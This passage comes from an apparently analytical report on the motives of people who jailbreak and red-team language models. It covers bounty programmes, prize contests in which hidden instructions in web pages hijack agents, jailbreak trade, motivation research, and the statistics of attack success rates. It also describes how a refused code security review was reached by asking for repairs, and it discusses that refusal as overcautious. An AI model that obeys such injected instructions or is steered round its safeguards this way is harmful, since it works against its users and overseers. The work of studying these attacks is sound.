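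Few volunteers can compete for the two biology rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose participants from applications and make them sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI asks for each applicant's name, affiliation and experience, and the question about affiliation might have deterred the interviewee who did inventory at a weed farm. Anthropic decides at its own discretion how much to pay, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

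Prize money is also a poor wage for most people who compete for it. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new set of safeguards by making its model answer eight levels of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the model. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, which is about $162 per participant, and everyone else earned nothing. If each interaction took a minute, the average participant spent about 15 hours and earned about $11 an hour. They may all have expected to win, but someone who mainly needed the money could have found a more reliable way to earn it.

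The security company Gray Swan runs larger contests on a website called Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants had to take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material it would come across during a task, such as a web page. The best performer on the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne.

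Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack language models. Arena's community grew to about 15,000 people, counted by participation in its Discord channel, but he thinks it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked hard to keep people interested. Prizes alone don't seem to be enough to keep people taking part. However, the targets also changed from chatbots to agents, which take more technical skill to attack, so some people may have left because they could no longer win.

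The new Arena also offers beginners' challenges, certificates that participants can show to others, and a way for the best performers to get work testing real systems. These would suit P07 better than a cash prize, because he wanted a job. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, though he has an interest in saying so because he needs people to enter his contest.

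### Who gets the credit

Recognition costs developers nothing, and volunteers can get it without filling out an application. The Chaucerian "Baby Got Back" reached about 100,000 people, more than most professional software testers will ever reach.

A jailbreak is only text, so anyone can paste somebody else's prompt into a chatbot, take a new screenshot and claim the idea. The interviewees were generally careful not to take credit for other people's work. P10 worried that the interviewers had misunderstood his blog post. He told them "I didn't come up with all of that stuff" and pointed out that readers could see the original authors' icons or initials in the examples.

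This norm helps keep recognition valuable. If people routinely passed off each other's prompts as their own, inventors would have less reason to share them, and people would stop posting in the group chats. The norm also lets people like P10 earn a reputation without inventing anything. Inie and colleagues found that a few enthusiasts' collections became a resource for developers, who urgently needed help closing gaps in their safeguards.

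The credit can go to a pseudonym instead of a legal name. Pliny gave his VentureBeat interview by direct message under his pseudonym, and Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI* disguised his voice and a collaborator's. He told VentureBeat that developers had been in touch and were "quite impressed". A pseudonym can therefore gain a reputation, and even bring in work, but it would be awkward on a job application for someone like P07.

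Pay and recognition can conflict. Members of Anthropic's private programme can say that they belong to it, but they need the company's permission to describe any jailbreak they find there, even after Anthropic has fixed the fault. They also can't name other participants, so they can't publicly credit a colleague's idea, as P10 did.

Pliny did not take part in Anthropic's 2025 challenge, which had $30,000 in announced prizes. The Latent Space show notes mention faults in the website, failures in the automatic judging and his demand that Anthropic release the data for anyone to use. They also say that BT6, a group of 28 hackers he works with, has turned down jobs from businesses and isn't interested in work whose data it can't publish.

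The show notes seem written to promote the guests, but turning down money is better evidence than saying that money doesn't matter. Pliny's refusal is a little like the psychologists' "free choice" experiments. It isn't conclusive, because he gave up only a chance of winning, and refusing brought him attention. He had also told VentureBeat a year earlier that he did contract work, so he had no objection to being paid for red teaming.

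### Being told no

When VentureBeat asked Pliny why he liked jailbreaking, he began, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something." He added that being told this made him obsessively persistent.

Psychologists call this reaction reactance, an idea Jack Brehm set out in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). When people believe they are free to do something and somebody threatens or removes that freedom, they become motivated to get it back. The forbidden thing also becomes more attractive. People react more strongly if the freedom matters to them and if the threat is severe, and they don't react if they never thought they had the freedom.

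Brehm and his colleagues tested the last point with music. They asked students to rate some records and promised some students a free choice of one to keep. When these students learned that one of the records was no longer available, they tended to rate it more highly than before. Students who had expected to be given a record without choosing it didn't show the same rise, so the rise came from losing an expected choice and not just from the record being unavailable.

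A chatbot's refusal fits this theory quite well. People are used to typing anything they like into a search engine, so many probably feel free to ask a chatbot anything too. A refusal takes that freedom away, and a refusal with a lecture also implies that they shouldn't have wanted what they asked for. Someone who had only a passing interest in a rude song may want it much more afterwards. Players of password games such as Gandalf have less to resent, because they know from the start that the chatbot will refuse.

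Reactance should also affect when people stop. A defiant tester might be satisfied after getting the forbidden answer once, as a curious one would be, because that success restores the freedom. But if the developer then blocks the trick, the defiant tester loses the freedom again and has a reason to come back that the curious tester, who already has an answer, does not. Pliny told VentureBeat that people sometimes claim one of his old prompts has stopped working, but when he tests it, a few retries or a change of wording gets it working again. Reactance would predict this behavior, although he might also do it out of pride in his reputation for unbeatable jailbreaks.

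He also described a new jailbreak as "a personal victory" over all the researchers and resources on the other side. That sounds more like competition than reactance, and P15, who thought of jailbreaking as a game, might have said something similar about a difficult level. But Pliny also says he would like developers to remove safeguards, which seems closer to resenting restrictions, since a competitor would want strong safeguards to beat. His stated reasons are transparency and freedom of information, and he hopes that removing safeguards would make a future conflict between people and sentient AI less likely. An interview can't show whether these beliefs led to his dislike of safeguards or resulted from it.

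David McCarthy is defiant for a somewhat different reason. He distrusts AI developers and runs a Discord server for jailbreakers with almost 9,000 members, according to the April 2026 *Guardian* article in which Jamie Bartlett described Valen Tagliabue's tears. Because distrust is an objection to whoever makes the rules, a person who distrusts OpenAI might accept the same safeguard from a university or an elected government, while a person who simply can't bear being told no would resent it from anyone.

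P10 also distrusted developers, but he feared that they couldn't control their models, whereas Pliny complains that they try to control them too much. A successful jailbreak would please both men, but they would draw opposite lessons from it.

The size of these communities is weak evidence of how common defiance is. Latent Space puts the membership of the Discord server associated with Pliny at 40,000, several times that of McCarthy's. Some members presumably share the founders' views, but others may have joined to find a prompt that works or because a friend sent a link.

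### Wanting what the model refused

Some people want the refused answer itself, including about half of the jailbreakers in the British survey. P07 pointed out that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict even in small matters, such as getting a model to help him kill the roaches in his house.

Some of these users want adult content. VentureBeat describes a jailbreak for GPT-4o that Pliny posted within hours of OpenAI releasing the model in May 2024. It let users write explicit lyrics and get the model to interpret an uploaded X-ray. Someone who wanted the lyrics and someone worried about an X-ray could have used the same prompt. Neither needs to care how the safeguard works, and both would presumably have been happier if the model had answered without a jailbreak.

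Other people want help with their work. The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 looked a lot like ordinary programming. Willison (2026) relays security specialist Kate Moussouris's account. Researchers gave Fable 5 and two other models code with security flaws, a few of which they had planted, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to repair the code and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

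Willison and Moussouris think it is absurd to treat this as a jailbreak, because repairing security flaws is one of the most important things a coding model does. The government evidently saw it as a way to get information that could help an attacker. But a programmer could do the same thing just to get code repaired, without knowing that she had got past a safeguard.

Under Inie and colleagues' definition of red teaming, these people aren't testing the model unless they share what they find. The patient with the X-ray learns that a trick works, but if he tells nobody, nobody else learns anything about the model. If the developer later finds the conversation in its records and fixes the fault, the developer's staff did the testing, and the patient unintentionally supplied the material.

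Suppose a man who tricked a model into reading his X-ray posts the trick on Reddit so that other worried patients can use it. Other people can now check it on different models, and the developer can see it. He has contributed to a test, even though he only wanted his X-ray read. So wanting the refused answer doesn't stop anyone from contributing, but a person who wants only the answer has little reason to share the trick, which is what helps everyone else.

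People who need an answer can also notice when a safeguard blocks something harmless, a fault that keen jailbreakers may overlook. A programmer whose model refuses to check her own code for security problems has found a failure before attempting any attack. She could usefully report the refusal as well as the workaround.

### Where malice begins

A criminal can use the same jailbreak as a patient or a programmer, and someone planning a fraud could truthfully have ticked "obtaining the desired information" in the British survey. We therefore can't tell from its figures how many of its jailbreakers were harmless.

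People can cause harm without malice. VentureBeat asked Pliny about fake images of Taylor Swift that people had made by jailbreaking a Microsoft image generator. He replied by asking whether responsibility for such a picture lies with the person who wrote the prompt, the company that made the model or the model itself. A fan who makes a sexual image of a singer may want the image without wanting to hurt her, but that is a poor excuse for making it without her consent.

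Security companies report a trade in jailbreaks and in what people get with them. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers a study by Open Measures, a company that tracks attackers online. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the study, told IT Brew that a niche interest had become an ecosystem with a division of labour. People discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell on Telegram. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* reports that the company's researchers found jailbreaks of recent Claude models offered on Telegram in June 2026. Bitsight, another security company, followed this activity from July 2025 to July 2026 and found it on forums, in direct messages and in marketplace-style conversations.

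The trade exists, but its size is hard to judge. An advertisement shows that somebody hopes to sell a jailbreak, but the jailbreak may not work. Stevens writes in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that much of the early material was unverified and often didn't work. All three companies also sell protection against such threats, so they have a reason to find many of them.

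Hobbyists such as Pliny's friends set each other puzzles on Discord, and Open Measures found people developing techniques for abuse there too. Membership of a jailbreaking server is therefore weak evidence of a person's motives. IT Brew notes that breaking a model's rules can be safe and legal, and that criminals are hard to track partly because so little separates this from crime.

### Programmers and bug hunters

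Researchers have asked similar questions about two older groups whose members also mix pleasure with gain. For *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (2005), Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 programmers on 287 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Each programmer could choose up to three reasons for taking part. About 59% needed the software themselves, at work or elsewhere, 45% found the programming intellectually stimulating, and 41% wanted to improve their skills. A third believed that code should be open. Only 11% chose their reputation among other open-source programmers, and 11% chose a dislike of commercial, closed software. About 40% were paid for the work.

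The programmers had a similar mix of motives. Practical need and enjoyment were common among them, as in the British survey of chatbot users, and their wish to improve was like P02's. Pliny's demand for open data resembles the belief that code should be open. Only a minority of programmers were motivated by outright dislike of the other side, which is a reason not to assume that most jailbreakers are like the defiant ones who give interviews.

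But a selfish motive has different results in the two activities. A programmer who writes a feature she needs has a good reason to give it to the project, because otherwise she may have to add it again to every new version. A person who needs a jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret, because the model's developer is more likely to block it once it becomes public. Open-source projects can therefore rely more on people who only want something for themselves than public testing of models can. Project leaders also usually welcome contributions, whereas model developers may ban people who attack their models.

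Bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' software in return for rewards, do work closer to jailbreaking. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 rate the resulting factors, and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. Reputation was among the least important, which surprised the researchers.

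Many of the jailbreakers interviewed mentioned social credit, whereas the people Akgul and colleagues studied gave reputation a low rating. This may be because most of the jailbreakers already posted their attacks in public, while the other group had chosen a market that pays in cash.

Bug bounty hunters' complaints probably apply to jailbreakers better than their motives do. The hunters' biggest problems were with communication, such as companies that didn't answer or that disputed a finding. People who report jailbreaks have also complained of getting no answer. Hunters chose between programmes mainly by scope, meaning which systems and flaws a company will pay for. If jailbreakers who want money behave the same way, they will concentrate on biology, agents and ordinary software flaws, and leave most other failures to people with other reasons to look.

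Disputes may be even more common over jailbreaks than over software flaws, because success is harder to prove. A bug hunter can often show that she has read a file she shouldn't have been able to open. But when a jailbreaker gets half an answer to a biology question, someone has to judge whether it is detailed enough to pay for, and under Anthropic's terms the company alone decides.

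## How motives affect the quality of testing

Curious, amused, worried and paid testers may be good at different parts of the job, so it makes little sense to ask which of them are best overall. One tester may invent a strange new attack but have no idea how often it works, while another may carefully record 200 attempts at a trick the developer already knows about.

### Five measures of quality

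| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | What share of attempts produced the forbidden output? |
| Novelty | How different is the attack, or the failure, from those people already know about? |
| Persistence | How long does the tester keep going before giving up? |
| Reproducibility | Can somebody else get the same failure again, and how often? |
| Usefulness for repair | Can the developer change something because of the report? |

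These measures often conflict. A tester who reuses one reliable trick will have a high success rate but find nothing new, and may learn less than someone who tries ten unusual ideas and succeeds with only one. Persistence only matters if it improves another measure, since a person can spend an afternoon on a hopeless prompt.

The success rate of attacks depends on which attempts people count. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest whose entrants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded with 8,648. The success rate was therefore 12.8% of submissions or 3.2% of attempts, and the researchers use the lower figure. A hobbyist who remembers only successful attempts would put the rate at 100%.

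### Obedience and failure modes

Inie and colleagues found that their interviewees judged success by different standards. The professionals looked for "failure modes", or ways a model goes wrong, while the hobbyists often wanted to make the model obey. One interviewee, P19, called prompts spells and described first summoning the thing and then willing it to do something.

A hobbyist can therefore stop after getting a chatbot to explain tax evasion in verse, but a professional, like the bookkeeper with the tax chatbot, still has to find out why the attack worked. The hobbyist's result is just as new but less useful for fixing the chatbot.

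Hobbyists may even be better than professionals at coming up with new attacks. One professional told the interviewers that their team had begun with a methodical academic framework, but for the next systems they "went back to square one" and did what Twitter users, most of them unpaid, had been doing for six months.

Some hobbyists spent an afternoon on an attack. That is long enough to press the regenerate button hundreds of times, but not to find out whether the attack still works after the developer updates the model a month later. P27 called these problems "one-off", which suggests that he rarely went back to them.

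Time is also a crude measure of persistence, because a tester who keeps arguing in the same conversation may spend an hour struggling against what the model has already written. P10 complained that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only remedy was to undo until there were none. P05 would start a new session rather than keep arguing, so that the earlier text didn't affect the next attempt.

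Most participants kept no structured records. P01 described his as "kind of a jumbled mess" of notes and documents. P06, an exception, scored models in a spreadsheet and hoped to cover perhaps 100 of them eventually. Inie and colleagues don't say whether the professionals kept better records than the hobbyists, but note that the field had no public standard for keeping them. Even a tester who badly wanted to help developers would therefore have had to invent a system.

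Documenting an attack well doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed either. P28 expected that attacks exploiting real doubt about what a model should say would keep working longer than attacks that tell it to ignore its instructions. A developer can train a model to resist the second kind, but a report of the first kind may only lead to more argument about what the model should say.

The interviews offer only clues about how motives affect the quality of testing, because nobody scored the interviewees' attacks on any of the five measures.

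### One screenshot from a hundred tries

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer on 2% of attempts at a certain prompt. A tester who tries once will almost certainly see a refusal. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a tester who regenerates the reply 100 times will see at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

or about 87%. It takes 149 tries to raise the chance to 95%.

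The tester can then post a screenshot of the one reply that failed. It looks the same as a screenshot from a model that fails 20% of the time, or always. Assuming nobody faked it, it shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Such a screenshot doesn't require a persistent tester, either. If 1,000 people each try the prompt once, about 20 will get the forbidden answer, and only they will have a failure to post.

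Readers might expect to solve this by asking how many tries it took. That helps, but a tester who stops at the first success will still tend to exaggerate. Suppose many testers each keep going until the model fails, then estimate the failure rate as one divided by their number of tries. If $p$ is the true rate, the average of their estimates is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\ln\frac{1}{p} = \frac{0.02}{0.98} \times 3.91 \approx 0.08$$

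or 8%, four times the true figure. The average is so high because a few lucky testers succeed almost at once. One in 50 succeeds on the first try and concludes that the attack always works.

Testers can avoid this problem by choosing the number of attempts in advance and reporting all of them. Even then, someone who sees two failures in 100 tries can conclude only that the true failure rate is probably between about 0.2% and 7%. This calculation also assumes that the attempts don't affect each other. Regenerating a reply to the same prompt comes close to meeting that assumption, but adding another plea to a long conversation doesn't, as in P10's werewolf example.

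Like rechecking old faults, this is tedious work that suits concerned testers better than curious ones.

### What prizes may do to interest

Paying people to do more of this dull work may weaken the interest that made them volunteer. Psychologists call this the undermining effect, and economists call it crowding out. People who did something because they enjoyed it may start doing it for the money, and stop when the payments end.

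Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined the results of 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They looked at the two usual measures of intrinsic motivation, free choice (whether people go back to the task unprompted) and stated interest. They report each result as $d$, the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's, divided by the standard deviation. A negative $d$ means the rewarded people were less interested.

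| Reward | How it might work for attacks on models | Effect on free choice | Effect on stated interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| For taking part | A fee for an hour of attacking, whatever happens | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For finishing | A fixed sum for completing a set of attacks | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing well | A prize for a high place on a leaderboard | −0.28 | No significant effect |

These effects are fairly small. If you picked one rewarded and one unrewarded person at random, the unrewarded one would show more interest about 58% of the time at −0.28 and about 61% at −0.40, compared with 50% if rewards had no effect. Rewards for doing well reduced interest the least, perhaps because people who win one also learn that they are good at the task. Positive feedback on its own made people more interested.

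The free-choice results show what people do after the reward has gone. If they also hold for jailbreaking contests, some of the people who used to attack models for fun will do it less once a contest is over. The results give no reason to expect these people to attack badly while they can still win. The later drop should concern a developer that relies on volunteers to report faults every year, though it might not matter to one that wants 50 good attacks this month.

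The best evidence on performance itself comes from *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014), which combined results from 212,468 people at school, at work and in physical activities. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45. Squaring these figures shows that about 4% to 20% of the variation in performance is associated with variation in motivation. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance whether or not people were also offered an incentive.

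When Cerasoli and colleagues considered intrinsic motivation and incentives together, intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of performance and incentives better predicted the quantity. They also found something like crowding out: intrinsic motivation mattered less to performance when the incentive depended directly on how well people did, and more when the link was indirect.

If attacks on models follow the same pattern, a prize for each successful attack should produce many attacks, and contestants' interest in the activity should affect their performance less than if they were paid a flat fee. People who would enjoy the attack anyway should help with novelty, which is closer to quality than to quantity. A prize doesn't necessarily make attacks worse, since Cerasoli and colleagues conclude that incentives and intrinsic motivation don't necessarily work against each other.

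Psychologists have argued about the undermining effect for decades. Cameron and Pierce (1994) concluded from a meta-analysis that it was minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the analysis was seriously flawed and its conclusions wrong. Critics have continued to argue that rewards do no harm in general, and that they make people more willing to carry on with dull tasks. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: More Smoke Than Fire* (2013) describes several rival theories. Some predict that rewards can reduce interest, while others, including a later version of Deci's own theory, predict that rewards can increase it under certain conditions.

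The disagreement matters less for dull tasks, because people have little interest in them to lose. A developer could therefore pay people to run a known attack 149 times, or to recheck it after every update, without much risk of reducing their enjoyment. Prizes for inventing attacks are riskier, because many volunteers already enjoy inventing them.

Prizes may also achieve less than developers hope. Irsova and co-authors combined the results of economists' experiments on financial incentives and performance. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, they found that the average effect was weak, even in the laboratory. The experiments were not jailbreaking contests, though, and prizes could work better in those, where a skilled person may spend weeks trying to win thousands of dollars.

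### Three contests with prizes

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge that Gray Swan ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Each of its 44 scenarios gave an AI agent a job and some rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and contestants had to make it reveal another patient's records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded.

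The organisers gave out $171,800 in prizes for the number of successful attacks, for reaching certain quantities, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Paying people by the number of successes gives them a reason to find one good attack and use it everywhere. A prize for the first success encourages people to try something new, though it can also go to whoever starts earliest. None of the prizes rewarded measuring how often an attack worked.

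Contestants found attacks that they could use widely. One, a template with a blank for any harmful request, made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of the scenarios. But the prizes may not be the reason, because players of Tensor Trust also repeated each other's attacks constantly, even though the money they were stealing was imaginary.

Gray Swan also ran the second contest, which Dziemian and colleagues reported. It lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. The 464 participants attacked agents with prompt injections in emails, web pages and other material. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep its final reply from revealing the attack. All 13 models failed at least some of the time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

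The 8,648 successes don't reliably show how many new attacks people found. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but an attack counted again if someone changed one word. They later found 63 successes, across 21 scenarios and nine models, in which one person had used nearly the same attack.

The researchers chose 2,679 successful attacks to run again, and many failed even on the models they had originally worked against. At least half worked again against Claude and GPT models. Some of the attacks that failed may have worked the first time only by luck, like the 2% failure in the screenshot. An attack that works less than half the time wouldn't qualify for OpenAI's public safety bounty.

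Gray Swan's two prize pools each come to about $86 per participant, or 10 to 15 cents per attempt. Both figures are lower than those for Anthropic's 2025 challenge.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held a contest with more than 500 participants to test defences against prompt injection. They offered $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a competitor could take the prize by finding a shorter one. A successful attack scored 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads. The seven highest scorers shared another $14,600, including $8,000 for first place.

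Short attacks can help with repair because removing unnecessary words makes it easier to see which ones matter. However, the $200 prize also pays people to polish an attack that already works. The points give little reason to do this, since cutting a successful prompt from 100 tokens to 50 adds only 50 points, about 1%. If the organisers added up points across challenges, breaking a new one would add nearly 5,000. A contestant who wanted the $8,000 therefore had a reason to try every challenge, while one who wanted the $200 could spend all week shortening one prompt.

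Some of the results show that a success rate can be a poor measure of a defence. In one pair of challenges, contestants attacked the same task with and without PromptGuard, a filter that tries to detect prompt injections. Their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without the filter and 23.8% with it. A filter that blocks suspicious text should not make a model easier to attack. The people attacking the filtered version may have been more skilled, or they may have brought attacks they had already perfected elsewhere. Contestants who kept submitting shorter versions of a working attack would also have raised the rate.

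### Money and enjoyment in the same contest

These contests may not be good evidence of what paid testers can do, because entry was voluntary and people who enjoy attacking models are more likely to enter than people who find it tedious. As with Tensor Trust, the records don't show why each person was playing.

Averages are also misleading. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. If those people already attacked models for fun, the prizes may have changed which models they attacked that month more than how well they attacked them.

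None of the three contests included unpaid people attacking the same models under the same rules. To separate the effect of pay from the effect of skill, researchers would need to recruit volunteers, offer prizes to a random half of them and compare the two halves on all five measures. They would then need to withdraw the prizes and see who continued, since crowding out may not appear until the prizes stop.

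The contests solved the problem of record-keeping because their platforms saved every attempt, including failures that people would never have screenshotted. Dziemian and colleagues gave developers the attacks on their own models and gave the full set to the British and American governments' AI institutes. For record-keeping, the tools people use may matter more than their motives. A contestant who only wanted to have fun left better records than P13, who was worried about harm but kept his findings in scattered notes.

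### People and automated attackers

Developers can also use programs to attack their models, so that the attacks don't depend on a tester's interest or pay. Nasr and colleagues used several automated methods against 12 published defences, most of which had been described in their original papers as having attack success rates near zero. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

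One of these methods, a search attack, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write variations on earlier attempts, kept the most promising ones and repeated the process. Nasr and colleagues compared it with their human contestants on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 tries at each.

This result compares a crowd with a single run of a program, so it isn't a clear win for people. Hundreds of people might attempt a scenario, each starting from their own ideas, and the crowd succeeded if any one of them did. Only three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Nasr and colleagues think the search attack would probably have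 done much better if they had run it several times from the beginning.

The comparison suggests that volunteers' main advantage was their variety. An average contestant may have been no better than the program, but hundreds of contestants were unlikely to all get stuck at the same point. A contest that drove away all but a few experts could lose some of this advantage, even if those experts had the highest success rates.

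Automated attacks can also exploit flaws in the scoring rule. In one test, the program's score depended on how likely the target was to produce a certain phrase. The program soon learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue repetitions, but revealed almost nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to catch such tricks. A contestant who cares only about points has the same incentive to use them, whereas someone worried about harm has a reason to point out that the result is meaningless.

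Automation is much better suited to work that people find dull. A program can try the same prompt 149 times, save every reply and repeat the test after the next update. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that people had written and ran them automatically on 15 models. The 44 attacks in their collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

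The successes that took the most effort were the most informative. At the contest's success rates, it took about 200 attempts to beat Opus once and about 12 to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a contest paid the same for both, someone motivated by money would do better to skip Opus. An organiser could pay more for beating the harder model, or rely on people who like a challenge.

Language models have become far more capable since the 2025 comparison, and automated attackers built on newer models may have closed the gap. Developers have used Gray Swan's own automated attacker, Shade, to test leading models. Gray Swan still opened another contest for people in October 2026, with prize money from some of the same developers.

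## How motives affect which failures are looked for

A tester's motive affects which failures they find because it affects what they try to make the model do. Suppose two people open the same pharmacy's chatbot. One wants a laugh, so she tries to make it recommend something ridiculous. The other worries about patients, so he checks whether it ever suggests a dangerous dose of a common painkiller. Their goals give them different targets, meaning the system and kind of failure a tester concentrates on. She needs only one absurd reply, while he has to ask hundreds of ordinary questions and check the answers in a reference book. She may find that the chatbot will prescribe moonlight, and he may find that it gets children's doses wrong, but neither is likely to find what the other did.

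People's motives are loosely connected to the failures they find, because they also find things they weren't looking for, as the man testing the counselling chatbot did. Someone else, such as an employer or a contest organiser, may also choose the goal for them.

### What makes a good game

Inie and colleagues list eight games, such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism. None of them involves a believable falsehood, a leaked address or a model that treats one group of people worse than another.

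People who attack models as a game need a result they can recognise at once. Anyone can see that a model has failed if it prescribes human flesh as a medicine. A slightly wrong dose of painkiller is much more likely to hurt someone, but the player would have to look up the correct dose to notice the error, and nobody would share the screenshot. People who attack models to entertain an audience have even more reason to look for obvious failures.

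P13 described five of the eight games. He also explained the attack on the children's story website and wanted developers to know which applications they shouldn't build. He seems to have chosen different targets for fun and for concern, so we can't tell what someone will attack on a given day just from knowing that they worry about harm.

Many of the hobbyists also had the goals of a traditional red team. Inie and colleagues group the risks these hobbyists looked for as security holes, bias, toxic language and untruthfulness. Toxic language best suits someone attacking a model for fun, because it is usually obvious. Bias is much harder to spot in a single reply. If a model gives the violent criminal in a story a foreign name, the tester needs many more stories to know whether it usually does so.

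### Which harms mattered most to the interviewees

Several participants doubted that the most publicized failures were the most harmful. P18 agreed that a company needs a customer service chatbot that doesn't say offensive things, but was "less convinced it's of sort of deep theoretical importance". P10 said he didn't think "we care if an AI says racist things", because people would be racist or not regardless.

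Offensive text was also not among the harms participants raised most often, which included misinformation, automated hacking and prompt injection. Inie and colleagues conclude that most participants worried more about security and the new risks of these systems than about some of the incidents that had made the news. This ranking is rough, since the interviewers didn't ask anyone to put harms in order, and people may mention a harm often because it is easy to think of.

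P10's ranking might not change what he attacks. He was testing developers' control, so getting a model to tell a racist joke that its developer had tried to block would suit his purpose as well as getting a drug recipe. He would just describe the joke as a failure of control, where another tester would call it racism.

His argument also overlooks harm to the people a model is biased against. A model can harm them without making anyone more racist, or even being rude. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models assigned lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments to speakers of African-American English. A tester looking for slurs would miss a biased but politely worded recommendation to reject a job applicant.

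### Who decides which findings count

A finding has little effect if nobody thinks it matters. Some interviewees talked about how work comes to be seen as relevant, which Inie and colleagues call the "political economy of what gets recognized". Most results were public, but political and cultural incentives encouraged some kinds of work at the expense of others. Inie and colleagues expect these incentives to influence which risks lawmakers and funders prioritize.

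P18 described the disagreement as "a certain amount of squabbling" over whether to think about "murder bots" or "racist bots". He found it silly because nobody knew how to prevent either. That is a good reason for the two sides to cooperate on methods that would make any limit on a model more reliable. But they would still have to decide which limits to test first, because testers have limited time.

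The two sides can also disagree about why the same finding matters. P10 feared that powerful AI might kill everyone. Gillespie and colleagues complain that a lot of red teaming focuses more on "ungrounded, existential risks" than on harms that people already suffer. If a jailbreak produced a racist story, they might consider the story important in itself, while P10 might consider it important only because the developer had tried to prevent it.

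Gillespie and colleagues point out that the categories of harm in AI red teaming closely resemble those that social media companies use to moderate posts, such as hate speech, graphic violence and terrorism. The social media companies often learned about harmful posts from users' complaints and press coverage. At first they relied on their own employees to judge posts, and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities.

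A tester who finds a failure that fits an existing category can explain it in a sentence. A worry like P14's, that people will stop checking a model's answers once mistakes become rare, is harder to report because no single reply demonstrates it, and the model may be improving while this happens.

### The people who make the test sets

Some testers' choices affect later research because other researchers reuse their prompts. For the same study of red teaming as a socio-technical practice, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke failures. They used two websites where researchers share data and code to find people to interview, and invited 76, starting with those whose work was most downloaded and cited. All 22 who agreed had a background in computer science, and 15 were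 PhD students.

Some participants had watched other people's jailbreaks, entered competitions or wanted to check legal requirements. Others wanted to improve technical methods. One of them had little interest in rewriting prompts because he thought it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". Another cared most about repairing models after attacks, and complained that many attacks revealed only narrow problems.

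Despite these different motives, 20 of the 22 saw red teaming as a search. There are far more possible prompts than anyone could try, so they looked for efficient ways to find the ones that work. They judged a method by its attack success rate, its coverage and the variety of its prompts. The other two treated red teaming as classification, in which researchers decide beforehand what counts as harmful and then measure how accurately a system detects it. One looked for contradictions in dialogue and the other for hate speech.

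Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to people's backgrounds, and associate the search approach with reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. Their participants' backgrounds give this explanation little support. Only four people named machine learning or reinforcement learning, while 14 named language models or language processing, the field that supposedly leads people to the classification approach. Researchers may have treated red teaming as a search because most published work already did.

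Nineteen participants tested only single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. The three who studied longer conversations were the two who saw the task as classification and one of the 20 searchers. Testing only single exchanges misses failures like P24's paper clips, where he asked for a little more each time. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite Singhania and colleagues, who found certain models 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English.

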